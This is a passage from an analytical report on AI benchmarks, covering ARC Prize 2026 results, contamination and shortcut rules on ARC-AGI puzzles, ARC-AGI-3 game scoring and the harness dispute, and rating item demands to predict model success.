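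On 4 December 2026 the foundation released the results of that year's contest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize set in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026). A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

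| System | Date | Puzzle set | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | November 2025 | Private | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | Semi-private | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | Semi-private | 54 |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best entry | November 2026 | Semi-private | 56.7 |
| Yi-Chia Chen | December 2026 | Private | 91.3 |

With 120 puzzles, a score of 91.25% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so luck in the choice of puzzles cannot explain much of the rise. The entry probably also scores well above the average person, since the human average on these puzzles seems to be at most 75%.

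Part of the rise came from engineering. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. For example, they gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second. The foundation had already measured 42.4% for the same model without a time limit, so the model already had the ability but scored lower under contest conditions until its attempts were scheduled better. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had already written that engineering was the main obstacle to the 85% target, though they thought that matching people's efficiency would still take new ideas.

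### Did the test stay clean?

Contamination in the narrow sense is very unlikely for the private set, because the entries run offline. It is more likely for the semi-private set, which many companies' models have received.

Training on similar puzzles is much harder to rule out. Chollet and colleagues found a clue that Gemini 3 Deep Think had done so when they tested it. Their software sends each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, and the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to "Magenta (6)". ARC's published puzzles use those colours for 3 and 6.

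This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a model that assigned ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would get both of these right 1 time in 90. Other common codes number colours differently (on electrical resistors, 3 is orange and 6 is blue). Gemini must have been trained on a lot of ARC material and recognised the format from the digits alone.

However, the model could have learned the colours from public puzzles, other people's code or articles about ARC, and knowing that 3 is green does not help it find a puzzle's rule. The clue therefore shows that the model knew the test, but not that it had practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles or that its score would otherwise have been lower. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity has helped models with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but concede that they cannot measure by how much or tell whether developers intended this.

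The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* how practice could replace adaptation even if every hidden puzzle is new:

1. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and software checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The improved model invents and solves more puzzles, and so on, until there are millions.

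The hidden puzzles come from the same designers as the public ones and use the same kinds of ideas. If a model trains on enough generated puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle will be close to one it has practised on. The model then needs to make only a small adjustment, whereas a newcomer would have to discover the rule. The video game program that Chollet imagined worked in much the same way, by copying its response from the nearest stored situation.

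Results with generated puzzles are mixed. NVARC won with them, but Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles made no difference. Researchers could run a stronger check, modelled on GSM1k, by writing equally hard puzzles with different kinds of rules and measuring how far each model's score fell.

### Right answers and intended rules

A solver can also build the right grid from the wrong rule. Suppose each input shows two overlapping rectangles, and the output keeps only the one in front. If the front rectangle happens to have the higher colour number in every example pair, then "keep the higher number" fits the examples just as well. Someone looking at colours is unlikely to think of that rule, but a model reading digits might. If the front rectangle also has the higher number in the test input, the model gets full marks.

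ConceptARC makes such errors easier to find. A group that included Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute introduced it in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It uses the same format as ARC, but each puzzle is based on one simple concept, such as "inside" or "on top of", and there are several puzzles for each concept. The designers made the puzzles easy for people, partly because they thought the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to be useful.

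Mitchell's group then gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). They asked each model for the output grid and for the rule in words, and compared these with the answers and rules that people recruited online had given for the same puzzles. The researchers read every rule and decided whether it was the intended one, a different one that also fitted the pairs, or wrong.

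When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules were often shortcuts, and they stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the intended rule but failed to build the correct grid. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate them on text and underrate them on images.

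A stated rule is imperfect evidence, because neither people nor models always describe how they really reached an answer. Beger and Mitchell's later study, *PotARCin*, therefore tests whether a model can use the rule in other ways. For the puzzle with the grey cells, the five tasks would be:

- write a program that turns any such input into its output
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule
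- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out from a green, a red and a yellow row where the grey cells were

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried this with the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The three strongest produced the correct grid for 84 to 89% of the puzzles, and the other two for 73% and 63%. Each model succeeded on all five further tasks for far fewer puzzles, between 21 and 58%.

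That drop looks worse than it is, because a model with an 87% chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 50% of the time (0.87⁵), even if it understood every rule equally well. Beger and colleagues also calculate this kind of baseline. They mostly ran the models with little reasoning effort, and no group of ordinary people has done the five tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both, so many of its failures were lapses on puzzles it could solve.

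A more telling finding is that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then contradicted it, for instance by accepting a pair that the program would have rejected. A person who could write the program would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though only a test of people could confirm this.

Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles by hand, which they judge to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. On these, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8% of the time. The models may have done better on the public puzzles because those were in their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly used the public puzzles to train earlier models and Claude Opus 4.6, which was in the study. But the new puzzles are also harder, and the researchers only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each one, so the results don't separate the effect of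 familiarity from that of difficulty.

A solver can depart from the intended rule without making a mistake. The pairs with grey cells do not show what should happen in a grid nine cells wide. One existing program for generating more pairs divides rows of that width into left, middle and right thirds. Another generates only three-by-three grids. Both programs are consistent with every example, so even a highly intelligent solver could not tell which one matches the designer's intention.

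### What an ARC score supports

Chen's 91.25% is solid evidence of skill at puzzles of this kind, including ones that neither the system nor its developer had seen. It is much less clear evidence of efficient learning as Chollet defines it, because a system that has practised on millions of similar puzzles has little left to work out for each new one. By Chollet's formula, the network that trained from scratch and scored 35.69% could rank above the winner, unless it also practised on a vast number of generated puzzles. Nobody has measured either system's priors and experience.

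The scores are even weaker evidence that machines abstract the way people do. On ConceptARC, models matched people's accuracy but used different rules, a kind of difference that measurement invariance excludes. The models in those studies date from 2025 and early 2026, so later ones may state and use the intended rules more reliably.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also defends the test by arguing that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 coincided with the rise of useful coding agents in 2025. The timing is right, and the test stayed hard while models grew larger without learning to reason, which is a point in its favor. But many measures of AI rose in those two years, and one sequence of events cannot show that a model with a higher ARC score is better at unfamiliar work than another model of the same age. Testing that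 would require giving models with a range of ARC scores a set of jobs that none of them had trained for.

The foundation has concluded that hidden items should differ in kind from anything a test maker publishes. Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

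## Tests of learning by acting in an unfamiliar game

Outside tests, people often have to learn by gathering evidence themselves, as when someone with a new phone and no manual presses things to see what happens. Grid puzzles don't require this, because the designer supplies all the evidence. On 25 March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, to test this kind of learning.

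### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press five keys or an undo button, or click on a cell, but each game uses only some of these actions. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so reflexes don't matter. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report, sets out to test four abilities: exploring, working out the rules, guessing the goal and planning. In a game that requires all four, a player might find that the first four keys move a blue square up, down, left and right, and that an L-shape in the corner of the screen makes a quarter turn when the square touches a yellow patch. A box elsewhere contains another L-shape at a different angle. The player might guess that the two shapes have to match before the square enters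 the box, and then look for a short route that touches the patch the right number of times.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, while later ones combine what the player has learned so far, so remembering earlier levels helps. The designers allowed only core knowledge and banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They did not follow this rule strictly, since one public game, ls20, gives the player three lives, an idea from other video games.

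Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so that training on games like the public ones helps less.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, and considered the games too similar if it could. If each game takes a 400-line program, the separate solutions total 800 lines, so the games would fail only if a joint program had 400 lines or fewer, which is no longer than the solution to one game. If the solutions had 300 lines in common, the joint program would need 500 lines and the games would pass. The check therefore catches near-copies, but a system that has learned one game could still have a useful start on another.

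Another check was that, beyond the easy first level, a player choosing actions at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions the system takes to finish each level, compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 25, its score for the level is (20 ÷ 25)², or 64%. It would get 25% with 40 actions and 4% with 100. The foundation normally stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a solution that needs more than that gets nothing. A model that beats the baseline can get up to 115% for a level, which can make up for a weaker result on another level of the same game.

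Only actions in the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves, and so can a person.

Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 21. A model that finishes the first four levels with 64% on each, then gets stuck, scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.64 ÷ 21 ≈ 30%

The final score is the average over all the games. It combines how many levels a system finishes with how efficiently it finishes them. A system could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on the levels it finishes but failing many of the later ones.

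### How well people do

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sums up the results at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first half needs explaining.

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants got one attempt per game and had to stop after about 20 minutes. The technical report counts 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 people. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

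As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Over the 25 public games, the foundation's figures add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The hidden games are harder. OpenAI used the foundation's recordings to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

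The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the last level of bp35, it comes from the two people who reached the end. On these grounds, the forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison of 100% with less than 1% "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the desired result. That is too harsh, because the foundation published its rules and its data on the public games. But the post is right that the human figure is 100% by definition. A system that scores 100% matches people who succeed, which is a higher standard than matching the average person.

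The original baseline, set by the second-best player on each level, was higher still. The foundation switched to the median in April because one lucky choice early in a level could decide the result. The switch and an increase in the cap from 100% to 115% together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

### From under 1% to 100%

StochasticGoose won an early trial in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. This small neural network learned to predict which actions would change the screen and used those predictions to search for a way to win, which suggests that systems might score points without understanding a game. The foundation took care to rule out lucky wins in the 55 semi-private games of the finished test. None of the four leading language models it tested on those games in March 2026 scored above 0.5%.

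Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. According to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions.

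The foundation now uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. These are the scores on the semi-private games, in percent:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
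| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The first three models took the test in the official setup of the time, which was still changing. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, says that the foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. Some of the early rise in scores may therefore come from the prompt.

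The Standard scores of the last three models come from Faisal's coverage of the results the foundation released on 4 December. On the same day, the foundation announced that Tufa Labs had won its yearly contest, scoring 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but Tufa Labs built its entry for this test. ARC Prize reported that the team had also won an interim prize in June, with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

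### The harness dispute

A model needs some harness because it can't see a game or press a key on its own. In March the foundation used as little software as it could. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and its written reply carried over to the next turn. The foundation worried that a clever harness would contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of human players.

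The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

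The two results don't support that conclusion well. The harness carried over to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The game where it failed, bp35, was also one of the two public games that the smallest share of people finished. The experiment is better evidence for the foundation's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, so something else was limiting its performance.

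OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identifies a likely cause. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 screens. People needed about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently would have lost the start of that level before finishing it.

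OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other replaces old messages with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. News reports' comparison of the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% does not show which model was better, because Claude's score came from the harder semi-private games.

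François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that this could give some companies an advantage, but thought it acceptable as long as companies report the settings and the cost.

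Astra, released in September, scored very differently depending on the settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the Standard harness it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that it still scored 96.7% in the adapter with the effort set to "none". If that setting really turns off hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to keep, and its benefit must have come mostly from how it handled the rest of the conversation.

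The better score was also cheaper. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run $18,817, or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $15 a game in fees. (ARC Prize worked out that the electricity for a tester's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent.)

TNW points out that Astra's 62.7% is the proper score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many people used Astra's 99.9% instead, but that score comes from a different harness than Sol's.

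### One setup for everyone, or the best setup for each?

The case for having every model play through the same software is that only the model varies, so a difference in scores can't come from one company's better engineering. This common setup also keeps out hints from people who know the test. The foundation compares its official runs to a person who walks into the test centre with no briefing and no tools.

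A person playing the game remembers earlier moves, but under the Standard harness a model keeps only what it wrote down after each move. People also do worse without their usual memory, so nobody would test how fast a person learns this way. The Standard score therefore reflects a model's skill at writing notes to itself as well as its skill at learning games.

The Standard harness also handicaps some models more than others. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 score practically the same with the adapter, but Fable is 31 points ahead in the Standard harness. If the adapter scores are a fair guide to ability, the Standard harness lacks measurement invariance, meaning that equally able models can get different scores. The test is then unfair even though every model goes through the same procedure.

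Testing each system in its best setup has the advantage of resembling normal use. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so the adapter score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know how fast the product learns. But a lead might come from a company's memory software instead of its model, which matters to a researcher comparing models, though not to the customer.

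Chollet's line between general settings and custom software is sensible, but it will move, and a harness that the foundation excludes now could later become an ordinary setting. According to the technical report, the best ideas from outside harnesses are likely to end up in companies' own products. It gives the example of written step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

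| Setup | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | How well the model learns a game when it can keep only its own notes |
| Provider Adapter | How well the model learns a game with its maker's general memory software |
| Software built for such games | The same, plus what the designers knew about the games |

ARC Prize now publishes both of the first two scores, which is the best solution available. A model that does well on both can learn the games and keep useful notes. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the model's notes are the problem.

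### Perfect scores on the public games

Before Astra came out, outside teams had reached about 100% with older models. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system it describes as general-purpose. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that keeps the game's history in an external log. In the research behind it, retrieving only the relevant parts of such a log used about a fifth as many paid tokens as two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

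In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games with a score of 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's own two settings, so better software can greatly raise a score without a change of model.

These results are weaker evidence of learning than the foundation's own runs. Outside teams can't use the hidden games, so they normally have to test on the public ones. Anyone can play those games and adjust the software until it can play them well. Bedi also had Gemini 3.7 Flash play using manuals written by the GPT-5.6 agent, and Gemini scored 96.42%. This shows that one model can write instructions that another can follow, but it doesn't show learning on first contact, because Gemini no longer had to discover the rules.

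### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra could have scored 99.9% because it learns unfamiliar games quickly, because it had practiced similar games a lot, or because it had good memory software.

The software cannot fully explain Astra's high score, because the model itself was much better at the test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's July experiment and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra scored more than 98% on the harder ones, and without that help it still scored eight times as high as Sol.

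It is harder to tell whether Astra learned quickly or had practised on similar games. Some evidence favours fast learning. The semi-private games were hidden, and the designers made them unlike the public ones. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) puts the average saving in actions at 51.7%. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements in a shorthand it had made up, as one would expect from a system that was working out the rules.

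The action counts could provide a further check on whether Astra already knew a game. For each game, the foundation has estimated the fewest actions that someone who knows the rules would need. A newcomer needs some extra actions to find out what the keys do. A first attempt close to that minimum would suggest that Astra already knew the game or a very similar one, while a noticeably higher count would be evidence that it explored.

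One reason to suspect practice is that developers had half a year between the test's release and Astra's. The technical report warns that a company could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them. The foundation can refuse a custom harness, because it runs the software itself, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Practice on thousands of invented games could also teach a model to write down rules in a shorthand. If Astra practised this way, it would be like Ben with his million matrix puzzles, and its score would show skill at discovering the rules of small puzzle games. That skill is broader than completing matrices, since every game has different rules, but it may not extend to learning a job.

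One way to tell is to see whether Astra improved as much at other tasks, and the evidence so far suggests it did not. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra took about half as long per task.

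The ARC-AGI-3 scale magnifies improvements, so a moderate gain in ability could produce a large part of the jump from 7.8% to 62.7%. If a model's chance of getting through each level rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of finishing a six-level game rises from about 5% (0.6⁶) to about 53% (0.9⁶). The scale also squares efficiency, so a model that cuts its actions on a level from four times the baseline to twice the baseline raises its score for that level from 6% to 25%.

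According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, called the result a step change but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, while much of what people learn to do has neither. Treating the score as proof of AGI assumes that the ability carries over to tasks outside the test, and no score on the test, however high, can establish that.

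The test can also no longer measure progress for models that use the adapter, because the total score is capped at 100%. A system that learned twice as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same result. Scores with the Standard harness can still rise, but part of the remaining gain would come from better note-taking.

### A newly released game

Commercial games can serve the same purpose if they came out after the model's training data ended. OpenAI cites an example that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, beat a daily challenge in one such game, the card game Slay the Spire 2. The challenge is randomised, so the model could not have taken its moves from a walkthrough.

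The model's victory in Slay the Spire 2 is better evidence of adaptation than its victory in Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 game with many guides online. But Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and players have written about the first game for years. Its cards also state what they do, and the goal is obvious. The model had to plan in a new situation, but it had far less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 7.8% in the same month. One victory also doesn't show how often the model would win, and nobody measured how many attempts a person with the same knowledge would need.

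Chollet proposed measuring how much practice a system needs to move from one game to a similar one, which would fix the last problem. A sequel would suit that design well, with people who know the first game as a comparison group.

### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had also said it wanted to learn how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

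Invention will be harder to score than a game. A game ends when the player wins, and software can count the actions. If the designers of an invention task already know a good answer, they can check for it, but they may then reward rediscovery and miss a better idea. If they don't know one, somebody has to judge each answer, and nobody knows how hard the task is. It will also be hard to set a human baseline. The foundation has so far kept only items that at least two people from a small group of volunteers could solve, but in a group of ten people given twenty minutes, two will seldom come up with an idea that is new to everyone.

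## Rating what tasks demand and predicting success

Someone who reads that a model scored 99.9% on a set of puzzle games usually wants to know whether it could do other work, such as their company's accounts. Inferring this from the score requires premise 4, that the ability carries over to tasks outside the test. Psychologists check this premise for people by correlating test scores with later results such as school grades. A test has predictive validity for AI systems if its scores predict how well the systems do on other tasks.

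A benchmark average can help a company judge which of two models will do better overall, but it is nearly useless for telling a user whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 79.8% on AIME, the American mathematics contest. With only this figure, the best forecast for any AIME problem, however easy or hard, is a 79.8% chance of success.

### Item response theory

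Psychologists forecast success on single items with item response theory. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3.

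Researchers estimate each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty by giving the same items to many test takers and using software to find the values that best fit the right and wrong answers.

The formula also explains why old benchmarks stop being informative. In this model, the information an item gives about a test taker's ability is P × (1 − P). That is 0.25 for an item with a 50% chance of success but only 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance, so about five of the easier items give as much information as one of the harder ones. Esposito and Zhang account for contamination by multiplying an item's value by 1 − *z*, where *z* is the item's exposure to leaks and to developers' practice, so even an item of ideal difficulty has no value if *z* is 1.

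The method assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every test taker, which is doubtful for AI models. Suppose ten models of about equal ability read pictures badly. Two of them solve a picture puzzle and five solve an arithmetic problem, so the puzzle is rated 1.4 units harder. Among ten newer models that read pictures well, eight solve the puzzle and five solve the arithmetic problem, so the puzzle is rated 1.4 units easier. The ratings depend on which models are in the sample, and developers release new models every few weeks. A new item also has no difficulty rating until several models have tried it.

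### Rating the items instead

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating what each item demands without looking at who solves it. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had argued in 2012 that IQ tests were not yet for machines. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025 and the final one in *Nature* in April 2026.

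They rate each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, three kinds of metacognition (such as knowing what one doesn't know), understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, natural sciences, social sciences, formal sciences, applied sciences |
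| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere), volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

A typical problem from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, gets a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for logical reasoning and a 0 for abstraction. The volume scale accounts for items that are long but not conceptually difficult. Ten simple additions, all of which must be right, are harder than one but require no more understanding of numbers. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, for example 75% for a question with four options.

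To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues aimed for about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) to be able to solve an item at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They did not check this on people, and one of their examples fits badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds get it right.

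Zero on the scale is also meant to represent no demand at all, so that level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. An IQ scale has no such zero. But it is hard to say what "twice the demand" means when only a thousandth as many people can meet level 6 as level 3.

### Reading off a model's abilities

The researchers rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models, from OpenAI's old Babbage to o1. They then estimated each model's ability on each scale in three steps:

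1. At each level of the scale, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. To measure knowledge of natural science, for instance, an item with a 4 for natural science and a 3 for logic stays, but one with a 2 for natural science and a 4 for logic goes.
2. Work out the share of the remaining items that the model solved at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve.
3. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's ability.

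For Llama 3.1 405B and natural science, 3,785 items remained. The model solved 62% of them and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the share solved at each level would not change. Unlike in item response theory, the ability estimate does not depend on other models' results.

The abilities make some puzzling results easier to understand. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. These are its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning:

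| Benchmark | Correct (%) | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5 | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8 | Moderate to high reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1 | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3 | Reasoning at about level 4, sometimes 5 |

The last row also shows a limit of the method. An ability of 4.5 should give the model a better than even chance at level 4, yet the model solved only 13.3% of these problems. One likely reason is that each problem makes several heavy demands at once. If a model has a 50% chance of meeting each of three independent demands, it meets all three only 12.5% of the time. An ability estimate is therefore more stable than an average score, but it still changes if the items in the sample combine demands differently.

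Estimates above 5 are also uncertain, because the ratings stop there. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial data point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight.

Dhar and colleagues also want evaluators to plot success against difficulty, and they measure a model's generality by how narrowly its successes are spread along that curve. Oddly, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond gets a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets 0.43. A clean cut-off between success and failure raises the score, so evaluators would need to report generality alongside the model's level of ability.

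### How well the ratings predict success

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. It takes an item's 19 numbers and estimates the chance that the model will solve the item.

The study measured accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gave a higher forecast of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a benchmark average scores 0.5 because it gives every item the same forecast.

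The ratings-based predictors scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the better ones. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the items also scored 0.84, but it took much more compute. On tasks left out of training, the predictors scored 0.81 and the Llama model 0.79. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the predictors scored 0.75 and the Llama model's score fell further. The predicted success rates were also about right on average, typically differing from the actual rates by 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

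This is much better than a benchmark average can do, and it is direct evidence on premise 4. But an AUROC of 0.75 still means the predictor puts a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that moving to new benchmarks hurt predictions most for reasoning models, now the most important kind. They attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. All the models they tested came out before March 2025.

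The new benchmarks were also quite similar to the old ones. All consist of text questions with checkable answers. The researchers removed over a quarter of the original items, mostly because the answer key seemed doubtful or two language models disagreed about the marking. The study therefore shows that results on some exam questions predict results on others, but it did not test whether they predict how well a model manages a project.

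Good prediction also does not show that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. Six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all 18.

### What existing benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues say its items should average at least 2 on the scales it is supposed to measure and vary widely on them, with a standard deviation of at least 1. The items should average below 2 on all other scales.

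None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. The questions in a civil service examination, which its designers describe as a test of logical reasoning, varied most in how much applied and social science they required. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied most in how much attention it takes to find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and some reasonable tests fail them. A benchmark of only level 4 logic problems would fail for lack of variety, though it could separate strong models very well. Word problems also inevitably require reading. Still, the mismatches are a good reason not to take a benchmark's name as a description of what it tests.

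The atypicality scale is meant to deal with contamination. Zhou and colleagues attribute the very high scores on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, to low atypicality. GPT-4o got 98.3% of them right. However, the rating is based only on how likely an item is to have appeared somewhere, so it is the same whether or not a particular model has memorised the answer. The researchers have also published their rated items, so later models may train on them. Evaluators can rate new items instead, which keeps results comparable.

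### A language model as the rater

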